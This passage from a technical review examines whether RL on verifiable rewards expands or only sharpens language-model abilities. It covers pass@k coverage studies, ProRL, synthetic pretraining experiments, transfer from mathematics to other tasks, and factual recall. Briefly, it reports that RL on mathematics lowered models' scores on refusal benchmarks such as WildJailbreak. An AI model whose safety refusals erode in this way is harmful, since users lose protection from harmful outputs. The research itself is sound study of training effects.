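A trained model's answers vary less than its base model's, and this alone could lower pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues tested this by sampling the trained model with more randomness, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. This raised its pass@k at large k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 also raised it slightly.

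Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k curve was well above the original's at every k tested. DeepSeek-R1's answers can contain steps that the smaller model would almost never sample on its own.

The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In their talk there, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a near-frontier reasoning model trained purely with RL, and reported the same pattern. They limit the claim to current methods and leave open whether much more RL could extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

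### Longer training on more varied tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to think at length through distillation, then trained it with RL for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. On some tasks, the starting model never produced a right answer in any of their samples, while the trained model was right every time.

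The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining text. The clearest gains in *ProRL* were on unfamiliar puzzles, and Liu and colleagues also report that coverage stayed flat or fell on some tests, mostly in mathematics.

Training length and data variety may also explain part of the difference, since the longest run in the table above lasted 450 steps and used 2,000 problems of one kind. The starting model is a less likely explanation, because one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested also began from a distilled model, and its base still overtook it.

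It's also hard to show that a model could never solve a problem. One that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1%. It may even reach the solution but fail to give it in the required format. And since GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout fails, the model probably produced some right answers to these puzzles during training, perhaps after practice on easier ones. In this way, a model could go from almost never solving a puzzle to always solving it without any sudden discovery.

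Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version, ProRL v2, after 3,000 training steps. Of 800 physics and mathematics problems, the model reliably solved only three that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. Because its training data included physics, this result limits how widely the original finding applies, but it doesn't refute the finding, because the test had no puzzles of the kind on which the first version improved most.

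### Experiments in which the pretraining data are known

With most released models, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the pretraining text already covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all their own data. A program created arithmetic problems by linking quantities together, then turned each into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of operations set the difficulty. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as right only if every intermediate step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

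They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range the model had trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the "edge of competence", hard for the model but not impossible.

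They suggest that this reconciles Yue and colleagues with *ProRL*, because ordinary mathematics is well covered in pretraining and unusual puzzles are not. This explanation is only partly convincing. In the synthetic experiment, the base model already solved nearly all the shorter problems within 128 attempts, so RL had almost no room to raise coverage. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the base model missed 31% of the held-out problems even with 256 attempts, and RL still didn't raise coverage. Those problems may have been too hard for the model to learn from, or 2,000 training problems may have been too few.

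#### Small amounts of pretraining that make RL work

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether RL could extend a skill to a new setting. They pretrained models on problems of every length set in one kind of story, plus a varying number of the simplest problems, with only two operations, set in a second kind. They then used RL on problems of every length from both. When the second kind made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. At 1%, RL greatly improved their performance on the second kind, even on problems with 20 operations. RL could therefore teach the models to combine simple steps into long solutions in the new setting, but only if pretraining had included enough simple problems from that setting.

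Next-token training on worked examples can provide part of the same preparation. With total compute fixed, the researchers replaced some of the RL with this kind of training, called mid-training, on problems of 11 to 14 operations. The combination did 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for RL still helped on those problems, but a small amount of RL was enough for the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations.

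#### RL on unfinished models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues studied how much pretraining a model needs before RL can improve it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical text, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy on grade-school word problems with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL. In a copy pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, RL alone raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32.

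When RL came after SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL expands what a pretrained model can do when applied to it directly, and that sharpening appears only when SFT comes first. They attribute this to SFT having already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which leaves the model little to discover during RL.

A rise in pass@32 is weak evidence of expansion, though, because it can come from problems the base model could already solve. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and RL raises this to once in 20. Pass@32 jumps from 15% to 81%. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the base models often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the trained ones. The mathematics models in that study went straight from pretraining to RL, and their coverage still fell, so a separate SFT stage can't be the only cause of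 sharpening. Qwen2.5's pretraining may have included something similar to SFT, since Zhang and colleagues cite work that gives a mid-training stage as the reason it responds unusually well to RL.

The early gains were also unreliable. Some RL runs on copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining failed to improve, and the reported scores leave those runs out. RL compared less favorably with SFT on harder competition problems. On those problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining increased the gain from RL far more than quadrupling the model's size did. When SFT used about 23 different solutions to each problem instead of one, it beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32. Like the distillation result, this suggests that varied outside examples widen coverage more reliably than RL does.

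*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of chess, found that RL gave limited gains when it began from weakly pretrained copies of a model, and that it raised pass@1 without consistently raising pass@16. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from results like these that any account of what RL does must also describe the model it starts from.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

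These controlled models are tiny by current standards. Yang examined 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with RL on competition mathematics. Their starting models already produced long reasoning, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left unresolved. Yang asked how much of the gain in pass@1 came from solving new problems, and how much from answering within the token budget or making fewer mistakes.

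A model's pass@1 is the share of answers it finishes within the budget multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, scoring 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, scoring 54%. Yang would attribute 18 points of this 24-point gain to finishing more answers, multiplying the 30-point increase in finished answers by the trained model's 60% accuracy on them. The other 6 points, which Yang calls reliability, are the 10-point increase in accuracy multiplied by the base model's 60% finishing rate.

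The third part, reach, measures newly solved problems. Yang adds up the trained model's success rates on the problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Because a model can fail all eight attempts by bad luck, Yang subtracts the same sum with the two models swapped, then divides the difference by the total number of problems. Yang calculates the other two parts so that all three add up to the change in pass@1.

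At budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the base models often hit the limit before finishing an answer. On physics, they finished between 12% and 65% of their answers. Changes in how often models finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores at these budgets, counting losses as well as gains. Yang then examined the problems on which RL had helped at 4,000 tokens by making the model finish more often. On these, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44% at that budget, but the base models scored 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens. For problems chosen in the same way at 8,000 tokens, giving the base models the larger budget closed most of the gap.

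The results differ at the longer budgets that most of the developers had used in training. For sixteen of the twenty models, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers at that budget. In this group, greater reliability added an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more answers added 0.2.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems, and it averaged 0.3 on the main physics set. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only 5 held up as new ability in physics. For 121 of the cases, Yang drew 56 more answers each from the base model, which then solved 87. In others, the trained model failed when it tried again, or the result depended on how the answer was written.

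Even the gains in reliability seem to come from steps the base model could already produce. Yang had a language model compare right and wrong solutions to 40 problems that the base model solved only sometimes. The comparison identified 26 decisive steps, all of which appeared in the base model's other attempts. Often the base model had written the step but failed to carry it through. On 12 of the 40 problems, the right and wrong solutions differed only in the form of the answer or its grading, so part of the measured reliability is an artefact of strict marking.

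#### How far the split can be trusted

This single-author preprint relies heavily on language models to read solutions, and it leaves out models that had only been pretrained. Nearly all of its starting models had learned from stronger teachers, which may have left less for RL to add. The main physics set excluded problems that another model never solved, which limits how much reach it could show, but a harder set without that filter gave at most 1.8 points.

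The definition of reach is also strict. If the base model gets a problem wrong seven times and runs out of tokens once, the problem doesn't count towards reach, even if the trained model always solves it. Between a tenth and a third of the physics gain came from problems that the base model never got right but sometimes left unfinished. Counting those problems as unsolved by the base model would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, but leave it below 2 points for nearly all the other models Yang rechecked. The low figure for reach is therefore fairly robust for most of the models, but less so for ProRL v2, where the case for new abilities is strongest.

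In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang also tried to supply missing knowledge during RL by adding hints, a teacher's solutions or other guidance on how to set up difficult physics problems. Four of the five methods could be evaluated on new problems, and none of those clearly did better than ordinary RL. Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28% but had no effect on other hard problems. The runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they provide little evidence about training on the scale of *ProRL*.

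### Whether pass@k is the right test

High coverage is of little practical use in long tasks if success at each step is rare. Suppose a job takes three consecutive steps, and a model gets each one right once in 1,000 attempts. The model will need about 3,000 attempts if a program can check each step separately, but about a billion if the program can check only the finished job. Training that made success at each step nearly certain would let the model usually finish the job on its first attempt.

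On this view, testing models on single problems doesn't measure sharpening's most valuable effect. Yue and colleagues used problems that a model solves in one answer, so their results don't rule out large gains on long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large software project. They suggest that RL in which a model acts over many turns might overcome the limits they found.

Someone who believes that RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has can accept all this and still argue that the base model's coverage limits what RL can achieve. On this view, a trained model will fail any task that requires a step the base model never samples, however reliable it becomes at the other steps.

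The limit on what models can gain from training may be far off, because small improvements in reliability can greatly raise the success rate on long jobs. A model that has a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a job of 100 independent steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the job 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, the difference would be only 0.9 percentage points.

The ceiling may also rise during training. RL samples rollouts from the current model, which after thousands of updates may often write things that the original hardly ever wrote. Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting the practice problems as training goes on, because some that were too hard at first will have become solvable. If each round of training makes new successes likely enough to be sampled and rewarded, the original model's coverage limits only the first round. This may have happened with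 the puzzles in *ProRL*, but the runs by Yue and colleagues show no sign of it.

RL may also fail to make models reliable on problems they can occasionally solve. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed problems that small models solved less than 10% of the time before RL, excluding those for which training never produced a right answer. The models learned about half of the remaining problems but stayed below a 10% success rate on the others, despite being rewarded for right answers to them. Neither replaying earlier successes, nor using larger groups of rollouts, nor applying SFT on right answers from another model closed the gap between the two halves.

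In the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, the updates from these stubborn problems had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on the others didn't carry over. The model's correct answers to the stubborn problems also often relied on incoherent or mistaken steps. Coverage can therefore overstate what a base model is able to solve, because it counts such answers as successes, and a trained model that stops producing them has lost nothing useful. When Yue and colleagues read solutions from their larger models, sound reasoning seemed more common, but they checked only a few dozen problems.

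## Whether training on mathematics and code helps with other tasks

Even if RL only sharpens what a base model can already do, it could make the model more capable in general, provided the gains transfer to other tasks. Several teams have tested whether models trained on mathematics also improve in other subjects.

### Released reasoning models outside mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models that did well at mathematics. They used twelve tests in three groups. Four were mathematics tests. Four needed other kinds of reasoning: LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA Diamond (science), ACPBench (planning) and HEAD-QA (exams for healthcare specialists). The last four were supposed to need little reasoning: CoQA (questions about a passage, asked in conversation), IFEval (following exact instructions),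 HaluEval (spotting made-up information) and MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts).

Some models had gained far more than others in mathematics, so Huan and colleagues scored transfer as a ratio, the transferability index. For a group of tests $g$, it is

$$\text{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}}-R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

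$B_g$ is the set of tests in the group, and $R_b$ is the score on test $b$ before training (base) or after it (model). If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its scores in another group rise by 10%, its index for that group is 20. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the tasks in that group.

Most of the models had learned from worked solutions through SFT. In the main comparison, eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models had a positive index for other kinds of reasoning. For tasks that need little reasoning, five of the six RL models had a positive index, but all nine SFT models had a negative one, ranging from −3 to −166. The paper's headline finding, that most models fail to transfer their gains, is therefore mainly about SFT and tasks that need little reasoning.

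The two sets of models also had different starting points. All six RL models started from purely pretrained models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models that could already follow instructions. Those seven could lose more on a test such as IFEval, while a purely pretrained model can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected form.

### RL and SFT on the same problems

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained one purely pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions with long reasoning, and they kept those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO for 140 steps and rewarded only correct answers.

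| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HEAD-QA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

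RL raised all of these scores. The 11-point gain in programming is good evidence of transfer, since the training problems contained no code. SFT did almost as well in mathematics and science but sharply lowered most of the other scores.

The index makes the transfer from RL look larger than it does in these scores. It was about 80 for other kinds of reasoning, but the printed scores give only about 15 without ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold from 10.7. Guessing would normally score higher than 10.7 on multiple-choice questions, so the untrained model was probably failing to answer in the required form. Cheng and colleagues later measured 54.3 for the same untrained model. In the last group, leaving out CoQA similarly lowers the index from 29 to about 5. The index can also be large because a model improved little in mathematics. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning,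 had an index of 741 for other kinds of reasoning, although it got worse on two of the four tests.

#### Why RL did less damage

Huan and colleagues think SFT does more damage than RL because it changes the model's outputs more, including on tasks unrelated to the training. They measured the change in the model's token probabilities by KL divergence. On IFEval, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained without long reasoning. On MATH-500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

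They also asked the models to write an email to a boss, resigning from a job, and looked for tokens that the trained model ranked differently from the base model. The RL model's answer had 14 such tokens. The answer from the SFT model trained on long reasoning had 158, including six instances of "Wait". The SFT model had learned to deliberate and did so even though the email didn't require it.

The amount a model changes in training doesn't fully explain its scores. Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had moved from the base model's. On the tests that needed little reasoning, it had moved about as far with RL (36.9) as with SFT on long reasoning (38.2), yet the SFT model scored far worse.

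A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes better transfer more specifically to "on-policy" training, in which the model trains on answers it wrote itself. It reports that on-policy training transfers better with both RL and supervised learning, so RL's advantage may not come from the rewards. This fits with the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers changes few parameters.

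The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, so larger updates may also have caused part of the damage.

### The same problems with a second model

The 200-step runs that Cheng and colleagues used for their scaling curves also started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used 48,000 mathematics problems from the same collection. One of these runs added 5,000 coding problems. The team also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which could already follow instructions, on the mathematics problems. The table gives the change in score, in points, on the 14 tests outside mathematics (calculated from the published scores).

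| Test | Qwen, mathematics | Gemma, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +5.9 | +0.3 | +7.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 | +9.2 |
| DELTA (programming) | −0.2 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 | +7.3 |
| Science (science) | +4.2 | −4.2 | +5.5 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 | +17.8 |
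| ToolUse (calling outside programs) | −8.2 | +9.3 | −10.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +41.8 | +26.3 | +49.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 | +21.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 | −9.5 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up information) | −6.7 | −1.0 | −5.2 |
| WildJailbreak (refusals) | −8.4 | −1.7 | −4.7 |
| WildGuardTest (refusals) | −7.7 | −1.2 | −3.4 |

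After training on mathematics alone, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests and Gemma on four. On eight of the tests, one model improved while the other got worse. Both got worse at following instructions, at spotting made-up information and on the two tests of refusals.

Gemma's results are weak evidence about the effect of large mathematics gains on other tasks, because its own gains were small. Its scores on three mathematics tests rose by between 2 and 4.4 points, and its score on a fourth fell slightly, while Qwen's AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% to 33.1%. Several of Gemma's losses on other tasks are only a point or two and could be noise.

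The large gains on CoQA may also have little to do with reasoning. The test scores an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, so a model can score much higher just by giving shorter answers.

The two studies' disagreement about the same Qwen model is harder to explain. Huan and colleagues found small gains on IFEval and HaluEval after RL, while Cheng and colleagues found losses of almost 7 points on each. The untrained model's HaluEval score was nearly identical in both studies, so a difference in how they scored that test is unlikely to be the cause. Huan and colleagues' run also did much better in mathematics, reaching 55.7% on AIME 2024 in fewer steps. Something in the training runs must have differed, but the published settings are similar and don't show what it was. A single run is evidently not enough to tell whether RL on mathematics helps or hurts on a given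 test.

#### What SFT models lost

SFT gave Qwen the better mathematics scores in this study, with 63% on AIME 2024, but lowered its scores on 10 of the 14 other tests and lowered Gemma's on all 14. Both SFT models scored 0 on HaluEval, where every answer is yes or no. A model that had only lost the relevant knowledge would still guess right about half the time, so these models must have failed to give answers the grader accepted. Some of the apparent forgetting is therefore a change in how the models answer, though this may not explain a loss of 10 to 20 points in programming. The learning rate was again 50 times higher for SFT.

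RL can also introduce unsuitable behaviour. One ToolUse problem is a request for five facts about axolotls, and the right response is a single call to a program that looks them up. The Qwen model did this before RL. After RL, it wrote the same call, then wrote a request for the program's output, made up more of the conversation and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong.

### Fewer strategies for each question

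Cheng and colleagues then looked at how RL had changed the way Qwen solved problems. They took 240 questions from six tests of mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 answers to each from the model before and after RL on mathematics. A language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped the answers by strategy, without being told which version of Qwen had written them. A second language model checked its work.

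The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain number of positions apart in a list. Before RL, eight of the 16 answers searched a sorted list, six compared every pair and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 searched a sorted list.

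In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new to the model, since one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Some differences in frequency are too large to explain this way. On a question about finding nearby patterns in a text, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of matches, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster search. RL clearly made the faster search more common, but 16 answers are too few to tell whether the base model ever used it.

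### How a preference for a strategy carries over

To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues built a mathematical model of RL in which a language model first chooses a strategy $z$ for a problem $x$ and then carries it out to reach an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

Only some strategies are valid for a given problem. If $M(x)$ is the set of valid ones and $R(x,z)$ is the chance of carrying out strategy $z$ correctly, the chance of a right answer is

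$$R(x)=\sum_{z\in M(x)}\pi(z\mid x)\,R(x,z)$$

RL makes strategies that work on the training problems $x_i$ more likely. It also affects a new problem $x'$, because the model represents different problems in partly similar ways. Cheng and colleagues call the similarity $c(x',x_i)$, and prove that after training for a time $t$,

$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

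The fraction is the factor by which training has changed the strategy's probability on a training problem. The strategy's probability on the new problem changes by the same factor if the similarity is 1, and does not change if the similarity is 0.

Suppose the model has three strategies and trains on one problem. Setting up equations and listing all the cases both work on that problem, but replying at once does not. The new problem has a similarity of 0.5 to the training problem, so the model multiplies each strategy's probability by the square root of its factor, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

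| Strategy | Both problems before RL | Training problem after RL | New problem after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up equations | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| List all the cases | 30% | 36% | 34% |
| Reply at once | 20% | 4% | 9% |

If listing the cases is the only valid strategy for the new problem, the chance of choosing a valid strategy rises from 30% to 34%. If the new problem is a simple request for which only an immediate reply is valid, that chance falls from 20% to 9%. The training therefore helps the model with one task and hurts it with the other, even though both are equally similar to the training problem.

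With enough training, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, and uses them in the same proportions as the base model. In the example, it stops replying at once and uses the other two strategies 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. It can then no longer solve the second new problem.

The same reasoning explains why training on the same problems can affect two models differently: they start out favoring different strategies and differ in which problems they treat as similar. It also suggests why SFT is riskier. RL reinforces every strategy that works, while SFT reinforces only those the teacher used. If the teacher always lists the cases and never sets up equations, the student will eventually stop setting up equations too. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma lost more than Qwen after SFT because the teacher was also a Qwen model, so its strategies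 were probably closer to those the Qwen student already tended to use.

Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, report results that fit this account. They trained models with RL on one domain at a time and tested them on several. The models improved substantially on tasks similar to those they had trained on, but gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could disappear when the task required a different pattern of reasoning.

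#### What the model leaves out

The proofs depend on strong simplifications. They assume a fixed list of strategies, so RL can't invent one, and a fixed way of representing problems, which real training changes. They also assume that no two training problems are similar (a condition that Cheng and colleagues say they can relax) and that the model can learn to answer all of them correctly. The result about the final mix of strategies also assumes a tiny penalty for drifting from the base model. Without this penalty, which Huan and colleagues didn't use, the model would settle on whichever valid strategies were most common at the start.

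Cheng and colleagues' most important assumption here is that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new problem. They need this assumption to predict final scores, but it rules out one of the main ways RL might make a model more capable in general. A model that has learned to do arithmetic more carefully, for example, would carry out many strategies better.

They also don't measure similarity between actual problems, so the theory can explain a rise or a fall after the fact but hasn't yet predicted one. It shows that a change in preferences is enough to produce mixed transfer, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

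### Coverage on unfamiliar tasks

The theory also helps explain why Yue and colleagues and *ProRL* disagree about coverage. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that a model solves about once in a thousand attempts, and a shift in strategies can raise or lower its success rate on them. Suppose the base model uses the only valid strategy once in 5,000 attempts, and RL eliminates strategies that made up 90% of its attempts. If the valid strategy survives, it becomes ten times as common and pass@1024 for that problem rises from 19% to 87%, so coverage can grow without any new strategy. If RL eliminates the valid strategy instead, pass@1024 falls to zero.

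Cheng and colleagues found both gains and losses. BoxNet is a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. RL on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding coding problems to the training raised its pass@1024 to 67%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet rose from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

These results are among the best evidence of transfer, because neither model had trained on this puzzle and a rise from 34% to 67% is far too large to come from one or two lucky answers. They also extend the findings of *ProRL*, whose model, unlike these two, had trained on logic puzzles.

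On the mathematics tests, Qwen's coverage fell from 27 of the 30 problems to 25 on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. Neither change is statistically significant, and Cheng and colleagues found both fragile when they looked at individual problems. Of the two problems lost on AIME 2024, the base model had solved one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Of the two gained on AIME 2025, the trained model had solved one 24 times and the other once.

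The loss is much clearer in the programming results. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs of numbers in a list of up to 100,000. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs used a fast method that sorts the list first. After RL on mathematics and code, the model never solved it, because all 1,024 of its programs were too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, successes rose from 0 to 74. Overall, the model lost 22 of the 377 problems and gained 12, while its pass@1 rose from 20% to 32%.

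### Habits that could carry over

In Cheng and colleagues' terms, the strategies most likely to transfer are those that are valid almost everywhere. Several habits that RL on mathematics and code might reinforce are of this kind:

- Backtracking, which means noticing that an approach isn't working and trying another. A planner who finds that two trains don't connect needs this as much as a mathematician does.
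- Checking an answer against the question before giving it. In algebra this might mean substituting a solution back into the equation, and in a contract it might mean rereading a clause after summarising it.
- Writing notes that the model can use later without confusing itself, which becomes more important as tasks get longer.
- Following a sensible order of work, such as reading the documentation before writing a program and running the tests afterwards.

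It is less clear that training on mathematics and code helps models express uncertainty. Within a chain of thought, saying that a step looks wrong can prompt a useful check, so RL may reinforce it. But a right-or-wrong reward gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". In the final answer, it therefore favors guessing over admitting doubt, since a guess is sometimes right.

Other things that RL teaches, such as where a function belongs in a program, would help only with similar work. The effect on tasks without a clear right answer, such as judging whether a story is moving, is harder to predict. Habits like rereading and revising might help with them, but training on mathematics gives a model no practice in making such judgements.

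Some evidence suggests that RL changes a model's habits. Huan and colleagues compared how their RL model and the base model ranked tokens in mathematics, and the differences stood out for words such as "But" and "So", which mark the steps of an argument. SFT changed the rankings of many kinds of words, including ones irrelevant to the task. However, neither they nor Cheng and colleagues tested whether these habits caused the gains on other tasks. One test would be to tell the base model to check and revise its work, give it the same token budget, and measure how much of the gain appears without RL.

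General habits can also make responses worse, as the axolotl problem and the resignation email show. Continuing after the first answer helps when that answer may be wrong, but it does harm if the user asked for exactly one thing. Most of the tests on which both of Cheng and colleagues' models got worse require a short verdict, an exact format or a refusal.

### Training on many kinds of task

If transfer depends on shared strategies, training on more kinds of task should help, because a new task is more likely to resemble one the model was trained on. Dario Amodei similarly expects RL to generalise as developers add more kinds of task.

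Cheng and colleagues' run with coding problems is a small test of whether adding code to mathematics training helps with other tasks. The 5,000 added problems made up less than a tenth of the training set. The model trained on both subjects beat the one trained on mathematics alone on eight of the 11 tests that covered neither mathematics nor programming. It even did better in mathematics, scoring 46% on AIME 2024 instead of 33%. But it did worse than the starting model on five of those 11 tests, and its scores on ToolUse and IFEval fell further than those of the mathematics-only model.

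Huan and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner, a model trained with RL on questions from subjects including mathematics, chemistry and business. Its index was 263 for other kinds of reasoning and 39 for tasks that need little reasoning. When they instead used SFT on solutions to the same questions, the figures were 148 and −57. Both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base, whose very low ACPBench score probably inflates the figures for other kinds of reasoning. The difference on tasks that need little reasoning is more informative, and suggests that broad training data alone doesn't prevent the damage from SFT.

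Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, went much further in the number of tasks. They turned programming problems into 2,739 practice environments, each of which can generate endless versions of its problem with answers that a program can check. At any time, the model practises in 64 of them. The training system adjusts each environment's difficulty $d$ after every step:

$$d_{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(d_t+\beta\,(\text{acc}_t-\tau),\;0,\;D\big)$$

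Here $\text{acc}_t$ is the share of answers the model got right, $\tau$ is the target share, $\beta$ sets how fast the difficulty adjusts and $D$ is the highest difficulty. If the model does better than the target, the problems get harder, for example with longer lists. When difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, the system swaps the environment for another and may bring it back later. It also swaps out an environment after five steps with no right answers, or five steps at the highest difficulty.

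Xu and colleagues argue that the variety of training problems matters separately from their difficulty, because even an endless supply of problems from one template involves only a few patterns, and a model stops learning once it has mastered them. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and report that these outperformed models trained with other RL methods on comparable training budgets across a range of reasoning tests. This supports the value of variety for reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of general gains, because all the environments came from programming problems and the tests again measured reasoning, where RL on mathematics already tends to do well.

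Another approach is to protect the other abilities directly. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) mixes general training data back in during RL and continually gives more weight to goals on which the model's results are poor or fluctuating. In experiments on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that can also read images, this preserved general abilities and improved reasoning. The losses that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore be avoidable. But if a model still follows instructions because it kept training on them, that ability didn't come from mathematics, so a method like this can make transfer harder to measure. Transfer is also hard to measure in commercial models, because their developers rarely list the tasks they trained on.

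## What reinforcement learning does to factual recall

Reasoning RL looks least likely to help with short factual questions. A model can't work out a botanist's birth date by reasoning, and right-or-wrong rewards carry too little information to teach it many new facts. But models also fail to state facts they have stored. GPT-3, for instance, got many more factual questions right when its prompt included examples, even though they didn't contain the answers.

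A fact is stored if the model's parameters hold enough information to produce it in some circumstances. It is accessible if the model states it when someone simply asks. Knowledge capacity limits how many facts a model can store, but far fewer may be accessible.

A model can recall some stored facts more easily than others. As with unsolved mathematics problems, even many wrong answers don't prove that a fact isn't stored.

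### Training on factual questions

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Reasoning* whether RL improves recall when the model writes no reasoning. They used GRPO to train three models that could already follow instructions. The prompt asked for a single short answer. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

They trained on up to 10,000 questions from one benchmark at a time and dropped any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. To find these overlaps, they looked for training questions similar to each test question and had Qwen2.5-72B judge whether any asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

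The table gives accuracy before and after RL, in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.1, 8B | OLMo 2, 7B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5, 69.9 | 54.9, 65.9 | 49.4, 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2, 46.4 | 22.8, 36.9 | 21.4, 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5, 31.4 | 21.1, 27.5 | 17.0, 22.3 |
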